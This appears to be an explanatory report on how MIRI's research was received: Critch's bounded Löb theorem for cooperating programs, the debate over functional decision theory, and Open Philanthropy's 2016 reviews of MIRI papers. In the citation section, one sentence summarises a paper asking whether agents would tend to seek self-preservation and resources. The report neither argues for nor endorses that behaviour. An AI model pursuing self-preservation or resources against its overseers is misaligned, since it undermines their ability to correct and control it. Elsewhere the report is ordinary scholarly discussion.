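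With a small adjustment to the limit to account for the size of the opponent's code, any two FairBots cooperate if both their limits are large enough, even if the programs are not identical. They also cooperate with any program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

Critch and colleagues also consider a program that looks more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The theorem implies that two copies of this program defect against each other when k is large, because a short proof of defection is self-fulfilling in the same way.

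### From preprint to journal

Critch (2016) posted the preprint on 12 February 2016 as "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents". He had revised it twice by 31 March, when MIRI announced it. The journal published the article online on 2 April 2019 and printed it on pages 1368 to 1381 of volume 84, issue 4. Its DOI contains the year 2017, which suggests the journal had the paper about two years before publishing it.

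The preprint appeared in the journal under a new title, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), which may cause errors in citation counts. The journal version also reversed the emphasis. The preprint's abstract begins with systems capable of self-reference and describes "powerful implications" for game theory. The journal's abstract begins with the theorem, which logicians could assess without any interest in AI. It presents the theorem as a generalisation of Löb's theorem for formal verification software and theorem provers, and the cooperating programs come second, as an application.

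### Stevens's objection

On 24 July 2016, between those two versions, Patrick Stevens critiqued the preprint in a short piece, *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*. He accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted whether it applied to real programs.

The axioms of Peano arithmetic describe the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also fit other structures, called non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them. No set of axioms of this type can exclude such models. Stevens argued that the threshold k₂ might be one of the extra numbers. The theorem would then guarantee cooperation only for limits larger than every ordinary number, which no programmer could enter, and two FairBots with any ordinary limit might not find the proofs they search for.

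This mistakes the role of the threshold. Critch's theorem is a claim about the proof system, and k₂ is an ordinary number chosen from outside that system. If k₂ is 5,000, the system proves "p(k) holds for every k above 5,000", so that sentence is true in every model of the axioms, including the ordinary numbers. Stevens's transcription of the theorem also puts the threshold outside the system, but he then reinterpreted the whole theorem, including its claims about what the system can prove, inside a non-standard model. FairBot checks actual strings of characters, which are all finite, and doesn't operate inside a model.

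The published theorem does not have the weakness that Stevens feared. Critch and colleagues, who derive their version from the journal's Theorem 4.2, specify that k₂ is a natural number and place it outside the ⊢ sign. But the article's reference list doesn't include Stevens's critique, so the article probably doesn't reply to him directly.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) provided better evidence by proving a version of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Its threshold is also an ordinary number. Critch had assumed that the work needed to verify a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues specified an exact proof system and proved a weaker bound for it, in which the work grows no faster than a polynomial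 of degree 16. This bound is sufficient because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k.

Stevens's worry still applies in practice. Nobody has calculated the threshold, and an ordinary number can still be too large to be practical. For example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ does not fall permanently below k until k is about 3 × 10³². The real threshold could be much lower, since degree 16 is only an upper bound, but checking strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a cleverer search would let two such programs cooperate on an ordinary computer, and left this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues consider the full search impractical, and proved what their programs would do rather than running them.

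### Who cites it

This report has no dated citation count for either the preprint or the article. The journal's page for the article, in a copy from 17 August 2025, does not show one.

Four later works on open-source games, in which programs read each other's code, give some idea of who uses the theorem. Two are the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues and the Lean paper. The third, *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), includes an acknowledgement to Davide Grossi of the University of Groningen for an introduction to computational game theory. The fourth, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), reports experiments with language models.

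| Work | 2014 preprint | 2014 workshop paper | 2019 article | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and colleagues (2022) | cited | cited | cited | – |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) | cited | not cited | not cited | cited |
| *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) | cited | cited | cited | cited |
| Duclaux and colleagues (2026) | cited | not cited | cited | cited |

Three of the four cite the journal article. The one by Critch and colleagues is a self-citation. *Parametric Open Source Games* is probably an outside citation, though its reference list alone doesn't show how it uses the theorem. Five of the six people who wrote the Lean paper list EuroSafeAI as an affiliation, so their citation is in-field if that organisation works on AI risk, as its name suggests.

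The Lean paper makes the most substantial use of the theorem. Besides proving their own version, Duclaux and colleagues settled a question from 2022 about what happens when FairBot(k) meets the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from this symmetry, but it was not valid as it stood because the proof checker might treat the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system that treats them alike, so exchanging the words in any proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs must then play opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot(k), FairBot(k) defects and the other program cooperates.

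They also used Löb's theorem to correct an example in the 2022 paper. One program there defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but for large k it defects against every opponent. A proof that it will defect satisfies the condition, whatever the opponent does. The correction does not affect the theorem published in the journal.

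Language models do not reason with the theorem in either set of experiments. Duclaux and colleagues used them to write most of their Lean code, but the players in their experiments were eight fixed programs, including FairBot under another name. The team varied how much each program knew about its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when this measure was 0.47, and full cooperation appeared at 0.48.

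Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used language models as players. The models wrote Python programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, and revised them over ten rounds after reading the opponent's previous program. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied mainly on the history of play. In a separate test with 239 existing strategies, the best models predicted from a strategy's code, with more than 85% accuracy, whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, so they did not need a theorem about the length of proofs. They cited the 2014 preprint and the 2022 paper as earlier work on the same kind of game.

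None of the three known citing works is a logician's paper on provability or the length of proofs. This is weak evidence about logicians in general, because all three come from the literature on open-source games, and a paper on proof lengths could cite the theorem without mentioning games. The Lean paper comes closest to logic. It leaves the outcomes of 9 of its 78 pairings undecided because they depend on how long a system's proof that it has no short contradiction must be. Pudlák studied this question, but Critch had been unable to use that work directly.

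## Functional decision theory in philosophy: a journal article and a preprint

Programs that read each other's code, like those in Critch's article, can predict each other's choices. Philosophers who study decision theory have long argued about a human version of this situation, in which somebody predicts your choice before you make it. In 2017, researchers at MIRI proposed an answer called functional decision theory (FDT). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argued for FDT in a leading journal. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave a longer and bolder account, but a philosophy journal rejected it and it is still a preprint.

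### Death in Damascus

Both papers use a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned into a decision problem in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case in which you can either stay or pay $1 to flee. You value your life at $1,000, and you die if you and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting what you would do, and must go there whatever happens. Death's predictions are never wrong, and you know all of this.

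| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **You flee** | $999 | −$1 |

Since Death never errs, the two outcomes in which you survive will not happen. You might as well stay and save the dollar.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that you take them. Given that you stay, Death is certainly in Damascus, so staying is worth $0. Given that you flee, Death is certainly where you go, so fleeing is worth −$1 and EDT recommends staying.

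Causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular of the theories, ranks actions by what they would cause. Death has already chosen a city, and you can't change that now. If p is your probability that Death is going to Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1. Suppose you are 90% sure that you will stay. Then p is also 90%, so staying looks worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once you lean towards fleeing, you should expect Death in Aleppo, which makes staying look better.

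Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce proposed that a rational person keeps adjusting p, the probability of staying in Damascus, until the two options look equally good, which happens when p is 0.5005. Joyce holds that you may then choose either. If you decide with a mental coin weighted to match, you will flee 49.95% of the time. Death can predict the coin too, so whenever you flee, you will pay a dollar and still die in Aleppo.

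Under FDT, you treat your choice as the output of a decision procedure and ask what would happen for each possible output. Death has predicted that output, so if it were "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and you would lose your life and a dollar. If it were "stay", you would lose only your life, so you stay.

All three theories calculate the value of an action a in the same way. They take each possible state of the world s, multiply the utility of doing a in that state by a probability, and add up the results. They differ over which probability to use:

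- **EDT:** P(s | a)
- **CDT:** P(s | do(your action = a))
- **FDT:** P(s | do(the output of your decision procedure = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one quantity to a chosen value and updating only the things that depend on it. An ordinary conditional probability, like the one in EDT, also reflects every correlation between your action and the rest of the world.

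### Subjunctive dependence

Your decision today has no causal effect on the prediction Death made yesterday, so FDT lets the prediction vary with the decision for another reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If you imagine the sum coming out differently on one, you should imagine the same on the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and painting one green would not change the other.

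A predictor who models your reasoning accurately is in the position of the second calculator. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take only box B or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only box B, and is empty otherwise.

If your decision procedure outputs "take box B", the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If it outputs "take both", the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. A follower of FDT therefore takes only box B, as does a follower of EDT. A follower of CDT takes both, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed and taking both always adds $1,000.

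FDT recommends taking one box only if the prediction depends on your reasoning. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Her prediction is just as accurate, but it no longer depends on your decision procedure, so a blue-eyed follower of FDT would take both.

Supposing a different output is a problem because a deterministic procedure has only one possible output for given inputs, so any other is logically impossible. Philosophers call reasoning from an impossible supposition "counterpossible" and have no agreed account of it. MIRI compared it to asking how the world would look under different assumptions about the largest number in the set {1, 2, 3}. It also acknowledged that logical induction does not solve the problem, because it is unclear how to use probabilities for unproved statements to work out the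 consequences of a false one.

In both papers, the authors specify by hand what depends on the procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares called learning these dependencies from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

### The cases in the article

Levinstein and Soares conceded that Newcomb's problem cannot be used to choose between the theories, because philosophers disagree sharply about it. They relied instead on cases where they thought the right answer was clear.

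Their case against EDT is XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein had published in 2015. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true then writes to say that she sends this letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay her $1,000, or there are termites and you will not pay.

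Paying would be excellent evidence that you have no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. But paying has no effect on the termites. If the probability of termites is t, someone whose procedure outputs "pay" loses $1,001,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, and someone whose procedure outputs "refuse" loses $1,000,000 × t. Paying is worse by $1,000 whatever t is, so a follower of FDT refuses, as does a follower of CDT.

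They first argued against CDT with a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death is coming again, fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers you a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so using it to pick a city gives you a 50% chance of survival. Without it you will certainly die. A follower of CDT still declines the coin. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so the apparent values of the two cities add up to $1,000 and at least one always looks worth $500 or more, while the coin looks worth $499 after its price.

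A causal decision theorist could try to avoid the objection by revising Joyce's account of deliberation, so they added a case that does not depend on that account. In Death on Olympus, you can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501, leaving you $500 ahead after the cost of the climb. If you survive there, you end up $1 behind, because the climb costs $1 more than survival is worth.

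If Death's location is held fixed, going to either city beats climbing Olympus, wherever Death is. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb, so its followers go to one of the cities and get nothing. Followers of FDT know that Death will be wherever they go, so they climb and get $500. Anyone who thinks the climb is sensible must reject the principle that you should never choose an option that does worse than another in every state of the world your action can't affect.

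Levinstein and Soares also considered a case that might count against FDT. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth -30, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the lesion could change FDT's output, FDT would be unstable in the same way as CDT. They replied that it cannot, because a mathematical function's output is fixed by its inputs. The lesion must affect people in some way that bypasses their reasoning, and the original story leaves out how.

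In one completed version, some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever they conclude. FDT matters only to the rest, whose chance of having the lesion is still 20%. For them, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so they should shoot. Levinstein and Soares accepted that people who shoot might do worse on average than people who don't, but attributed this to factors the theory cannot affect. Critics of one-boxing defend CDT in much the same way.

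### Two routes through review

MIRI had announced "Cheating Death in Damascus" by April 2017 and planned to present it at that year's Formal Epistemology Workshop, a meeting for philosophers who use mathematical methods. In its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), MIRI announced that the Journal of Philosophy had accepted a revised version. It appeared in May 2020, on pages 237 to 266 of volume 117, issue 5.

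The journal abstract is milder than the 2017 version, describing both rival theories as facing "counterexamples" rather than "fatal counterexamples". It also omits a closing sentence about the need for a theory of logical counterfactuals.

An anonymised manuscript of the article blanks out the references to FDT's predecessors. The 2017 text of *Cheating Death in Damascus* names them as Wei Dai's "updateless decision theory" and Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", neither of which came from academic philosophy. A referee reading the anonymised version would have had to judge FDT mainly on its arguments.

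MIRI announced the longer paper on 22 October 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares made larger claims in it than Levinstein and Soares did in theirs, presenting FDT as superior to both rivals across a wide range of problems, including some where most philosophers find its advice strange. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and you can see the $1,000,000 in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that you should still leave the $1,000 in box A, because people who would take it seldom find box B full.

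They applied the same reasoning to blackmail. A blackmailer has set a program to publish information that will cost you $1,000,000 unless you send her $1,000. She threatens only people she expects to pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once they are threatened, but a follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are rarely threatened.

Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how often the blackmailer misjudges people. If she mistakenly threatens a refuser with probability e, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better when e is below 0.1%. In the paper's example, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average.

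In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) disclosed that he had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of review, a decision he thought understandable. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception to explain why the theory has found so little support among academic philosophers.

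Schwarz distinguished his disagreement with the paper from his reasons for not recommending publication, since he is "rarely convinced" by papers that do get published. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought this one met only the first requirement. He noted that the best philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and thought the paper could probably have been published after more revision.

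### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz began with FDT's advice, which he called "insane". Suppose that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and that nobody will ever blackmail you again. He thinks you should obviously pay. FDT can require you to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, even though you are already being blackmailed. He admitted that this example would not persuade anyone who thinks refusing is rational, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

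Schwarz then questioned the claim that followers of FDT do better, since the answer depends on the comparison. Of two people who have received the threat, the one who pays comes out ahead. FDT looks better only if we also count how often each kind of person is threatened. Schwarz thought it reasonable to count this, but the result then depends on the environment, because somebody might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT.

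His most original example is Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that they would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So if you follow FDT, you have children and are miserable. A follower of CDT, whose existence is already settled, stays childless and happy.

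Schwarz offered another way to get the benefits of refusing blackmail. Someone who would rather bring down a blackmailer than submit has good reason to refuse even under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to avoid such people. If he wanted to design an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

Several complaints from his report concern the formal theory:

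- Yudkowsky and Soares moved between two questions: what would happen if you took an action, and what would happen if FDT's output were that action. The answers differ in the blackmail case. If the output is "refuse", you will usually receive no threat, and so you will never refuse anything.
- In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If counterpossible reasoning works in that way, then supposing that FDT's output is "take both boxes" implies that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it holds a round square.
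- They claimed that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the maximising of expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences, carries over to FDT. The theorem requires coherent probabilities, and Schwarz argued that someone who supposes a mathematical falsehood doesn't have them.
- They restricted their claim of superiority to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Causal decision theorists can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

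He added that they had misdescribed the rival theories, and had not mentioned close relatives of FDT such as Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory".

### The defenders' replies

Some of the replies appeared under Schwarz's own post. In January 2019 a commenter argued that nearly all his cases against FDT are impossible. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a follower of FDT never receives a threat and so never does worse. Schwarz answered that he had meant blackmailers who are very reliable but fallible. The commenter had already addressed that possibility, arguing that followers of FDT would still do better on average. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers often do, but denied that average success is the right test of a theory of rational choice.

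A LessWrong user also replied that you cannot assume you are the real person. You might be the hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer considers when predicting your response, in which case your decision settles whether the real threat ever arrives. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real and saw no argument for why the hypothetical version should matter to his choice. This is probably the two sides' main disagreement. Defenders of FDT evaluate a way of deciding over all the situations it could lead to, including some that the agent already knows did not happen, while Schwarz evaluates a choice from the situation the person is in.

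In October 2022 a commenter pointed out that FDT does not always forbid paying the $1. By the preprint's arithmetic, if ruin would cost $100,000, a follower of FDT pays if the blackmailer threatens refusers more than once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz accepted this but said FDT would still require refusing a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

Procreation produced the longest dispute. One objection was that the comparison is unfair, because a follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and none. A defender called Heighn made this objection, and in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic replies that people who follow CDT are happier in this situation. Another commenter thought the story was inconsistent because your father's existence did not depend on his choice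 in the way yours does, so he cannot have faced the same choice. Schwarz replied that he had supposed only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice.

Much of this depends on what makes a problem fair. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the example of someone who punishes anybody who acts the same way as a copy of a particular follower of FDT. That follower always loses, although the punisher looks only at actions. Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the problem as unfair but did not know how to define fairness in general.

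Some defenders answer the complaint about incoherent probabilities by citing logical induction, in which a reasoner's probabilities need not respect every logical consequence. This partly answers the complaint, but nobody in these exchanges explained how to calculate what would follow from a different output. The lack of such a method remains the most serious objection because it concerns whether FDT is a complete theory, and FDT's proponents largely accept the objection.

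The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationalist community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not and had said little about it in public. The critic in the Procreation dispute knew of no academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, but at least one did, since Levinstein was an academic decision theorist when he defended it in print. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* later described the debate as an impasse.

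### The thirteen works on PhilArchive

A November 2025 copy of PhilArchive, an open archive that shares its records with the PhilPapers bibliography, listed 13 works citing "Cheating Death in Damascus". The table classifies them by who wrote them.

| Work | Published in | Type of citation |
|---|---|---|
| Weirich, "Causal Decision Theory" | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009 | Outside |
| Turchin, "Forever and Again" | Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 2018 | Doubtful |
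| Oesterheld, "Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems" | Synthese, 2019 | In-field |
| Greene and Levinstein, "Act Consequentialism without Free Rides" | Philosophical Perspectives, 2020 | Self-citation |
| MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, "The Evidentialist's Wager" | Journal of Philosophy, 2021 | In-field |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer, "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" | Philosophical Quarterly, 2021 | Doubtful |
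| Greene, "The consequentialist problem with prepunishment" | Thought, 2021 | Outside |
| Borchert and Spencer, "Newcomb, frustrated" | Analysis, 2023 | Outside |
| Fusco, "Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist" | Noûs, 2024 | Outside |
| Gallow, "Instrumental Divergence" | Philosophical Studies, 2024 | Doubtful |
| Isaacs and Levinstein, "Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich" | Philosophers' Imprint, 2024 | Self-citation |
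| Rothfus, "Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice" | Theory and Decision, forthcoming | Outside |
| Manheim and Sandberg, "What is the upper limit of value?" | Manuscript | In-field |

Three of the dates are earlier than the article's. The papers from 2018 and 2019 must have cited the 2017 version, so PhilArchive combines citations of both versions in one record. Weirich's encyclopedia entry first appeared in 2009, so he must have added the reference in a later revision.

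Of the 13 citations, two are self-citations, three are in-field, five are from outside the field and three are doubtful. The three in-field citations are classed that way because of where their authors worked. Caspar Oesterheld was associated with the Foundational Research Institute, which worked on the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI. Carl Shulman, who wrote "The Evidentialist's Wager" with four co-authors, had been a researcher at MIRI. Anders Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks in general, so his paper is the least clearly in-field of the three.

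Three citations could count as either in-field or outside. Oesterheld wrote his 2021 article with Vincent Conitzer, a university computer scientist. Alexey Turchin writes about existential risk from outside the main organisations. Gallow, an academic philosopher writing in a mainstream journal, uses decision theory to examine a standard argument for expecting catastrophe from superintelligent machines, but the citation is in-field if a fellowship from an AI safety organisation paid for the work. The number of outside citations is therefore between five and eight. One of the five is by Preston Greene, who had written another paper on the list with Levinstein.

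The abstracts give some idea of how the papers use their citations, though an abstract can leave out a discussion in the body of a paper. Only the abstract by Isaacs and Levinstein names FDT. They argue that EDT does reward people for avoiding bad news, as its critics say, but that Newcomb's problem does not show this, because FDT gives the same answer there without having that fault. They use FDT as a comparison and refer to its flaws, "whatever they may be", which is a weak endorsement given that one of them had defended the theory four years earlier.

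Greene and Levinstein probably make more use of the theory. They discuss how a consequentialist can answer "What if everybody did that?", and FDT deals directly with choices that other people make by the same reasoning.

Four of the other articles are close to the theory's subject:

- **Oesterheld and Conitzer** describe two situations in which followers of CDT voluntarily lose money. They attack the same rival as Levinstein and Soares.
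- **Borchert and Spencer** combine Newcomb's problem with a newer puzzle called the Frustrater, and show how hard it is to defend taking both boxes in one and the envelope in the other.
- **Fusco** defends CDT against a dilemma that Adam Elga posed for it.
- **Gallow** uses decision theory to ask whether agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources.

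None of these four abstracts suggests that the paper uses or disputes FDT, so the citations are most likely background mentions. They may refer to the new cases rather than the new theory, since a philosopher can find Death on Olympus a useful problem for CDT without accepting Levinstein and Soares's replacement for it.

The list of 13 also lacks the sharpest criticism, which Schwarz published on a blog and MacAskill on a forum. MacAskill appears only as a co-author of "The Evidentialist's Wager", whose abstract is about people who are unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT and does not mention FDT.

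### Citations in 2026

Two newer works cite the papers. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) lists the journal article among its references, along with work by Joyce, Nozick and Pearl. Levinstein and Soares wrote their formulas in Pearl's framework, so even an author with no interest in defending the article might naturally cite it.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites the preprint and disputes the theory. Its author moves in small steps from a smoking lesion problem to Newcomb's problem. In the first problem, a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and nearly everyone agrees that you may as well smoke. In the second, the lesion affects your decision rule instead of your desires. The third is a Newcomb problem with one prediction for all participants, and the last is the standard version.

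The author challenges anyone who sides with CDT at the start and against it at the end to say where the two differ. The author thinks FDT should still recommend smoking when the lesion affects the decision rule, since the choices of other people who share your rule make no difference to you. Defenders of one-boxing often ask why followers of CDT aren't rich. The author argues that this question would count equally against FDT in the paper's realistic version of Newcomb's problem.

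This is the clearest dispute of the theory among the citing works described here. It cites the preprint, so PhilArchive's total for the journal article would not include it. No dated citation count for the preprint was found in any database.

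## The reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016

Citations are only indirect evidence of what scholars think of a paper. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked some scholars directly. It was considering a grant to MIRI and found MIRI's research hard to judge, because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and much of its work did not belong to any one academic subfield. It commissioned reviews of individual papers and published most of them.

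### How the reviews worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It wanted a selection that favoured newer staff, since a grant would help MIRI hire more people like them. It also wanted to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI researchers and was now one of the funder's technical advisers. The reviewers considered five results:

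- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, from the 2015 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP).
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, evidently an early version of the article that Kosoy and Appel published in 2020.
- "Inductive Coherence", a preprint by Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a preprint by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor.
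- Logical induction, which MIRI presented in person because nobody had written it up yet.

Only the ITP paper had passed peer review. Soares had counted the two preprints as a single result and proposed the grain of truth paper as the fifth, but the reviewers did not assess that paper.

Each of the four written papers had two reviewers from among the four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside. Each paper had two outside reviewers except the ITP paper, which had one because few people had the right background. MIRI had asked for logical induction to remain confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying whether MIRI's agenda would help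 make AI safer. Afterwards the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

The outside reviewers answered much the same questions as a journal's referees, and also estimated how long someone else would need to produce similar results. The advisers also had to judge whether such work would reduce the risks from advanced AI.

### What the reviewers thought

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They disagreed widely about Kosoy's draft. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially more.

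Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two outside reviews of "Inductive Coherence", which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the known logical relations between them. One reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and that anyone acting on an early estimate could not tell how close it was to the final value. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the same reviewer called the researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but advised readers to take this with a huge grain of salt. The other reviewer wasn't very impressed either, but thought the importance of the result was largely a matter of taste.

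"Asymptotic Convergence" is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, and suspected that the researchers could close them with considerable effort. The same reviewer thought an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and write them up properly in a month or two. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

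Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications, and MIRI updated the preprint. The reviewer had also asked why the paper left out a standard method that averages several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, repeats the result throughout a batch, and reveals it only when the batch ends, with each batch longer than the last. The right forecast for every new batch is 50%, but after a long batch of heads the standard method gives heavy weight to a forecaster who always says heads.

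The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had considered the subject longest and understood better how the work could help, but he also had the closest ties to MIRI of the advisers.

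### The exception: proof-producing reflection

The ITP paper fared much better. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted HOL4, a proof-checking program based on higher-order logic (HOL), to be able to infer φ from "φ is provable". Löb's theorem rules this out in general, so they assumed that there is an infinite set large enough to contain a model of the whole logic. This is equivalent to assuming the existence of a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", which set theorists have long studied.

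The argument has four steps:

1. Define a copy of HOL inside HOL. Call the copy "inner" and the original "outer".
2. Use an earlier theorem, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is a way of giving its symbols meanings that satisfy its axioms.
3. Use the large set to build one particular model, in which the symbols of inner HOL have the same meanings as their counterparts in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that produces a proof of this match for each statement.
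4. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model. Since φ means the same thing outside the model, φ is true there too.

This works only once, because inner HOL cannot use the assumption again. That is a problem for a program that replaces itself, because the new version must be able to check its own replacement. To get around this, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite series of larger and larger sets. If inner HOL can prove a statement by assuming n of them, outer HOL can accept the statement by assuming n + 1. A program that will be replaced five times can therefore start with enough assumptions for five replacements and leave its successor enough for four. One adviser gave the example of an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

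The technique, called model polymorphism, came from MIRI's 2014 paper at the conference on artificial general intelligence. The same adviser thought it had never passed peer review, and Soares corrected this. According to MIRI, Fallenstein worried that researchers who studied only the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties were. Writing the software did expose difficulties that the theory had not, mainly because HOL lets users define something once for many types of object.

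The outside reviewer thought the paper was the first to demonstrate such a tower of self-reasoning, as deep as the assumptions allow, in a general-purpose logic on a computer. The reviewer estimated that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to begin such a project immediately, and found the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer's two reservations were that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

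One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But both advisers doubted it mattered much for safety, because they expected advanced AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and learned judgement instead of proofs. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper appears to have few citations despite an expert's high praise. A copy of its SciSpace page from 9 June 2026 shows an unlabelled 10, which is almost certainly a citation count because the site prints similar figures beside other papers. That is fewer than one citation a year since August 2015.

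The page names five of the citing works. Four are about software verification: a survey of the field, two papers on the modelling language Event-B, and one on tools for specialised programming languages. These four are probably outside citations, and their summaries do not mention AI. The fifth is Tom Everitt's *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which could count as in-field depending on who funded it.

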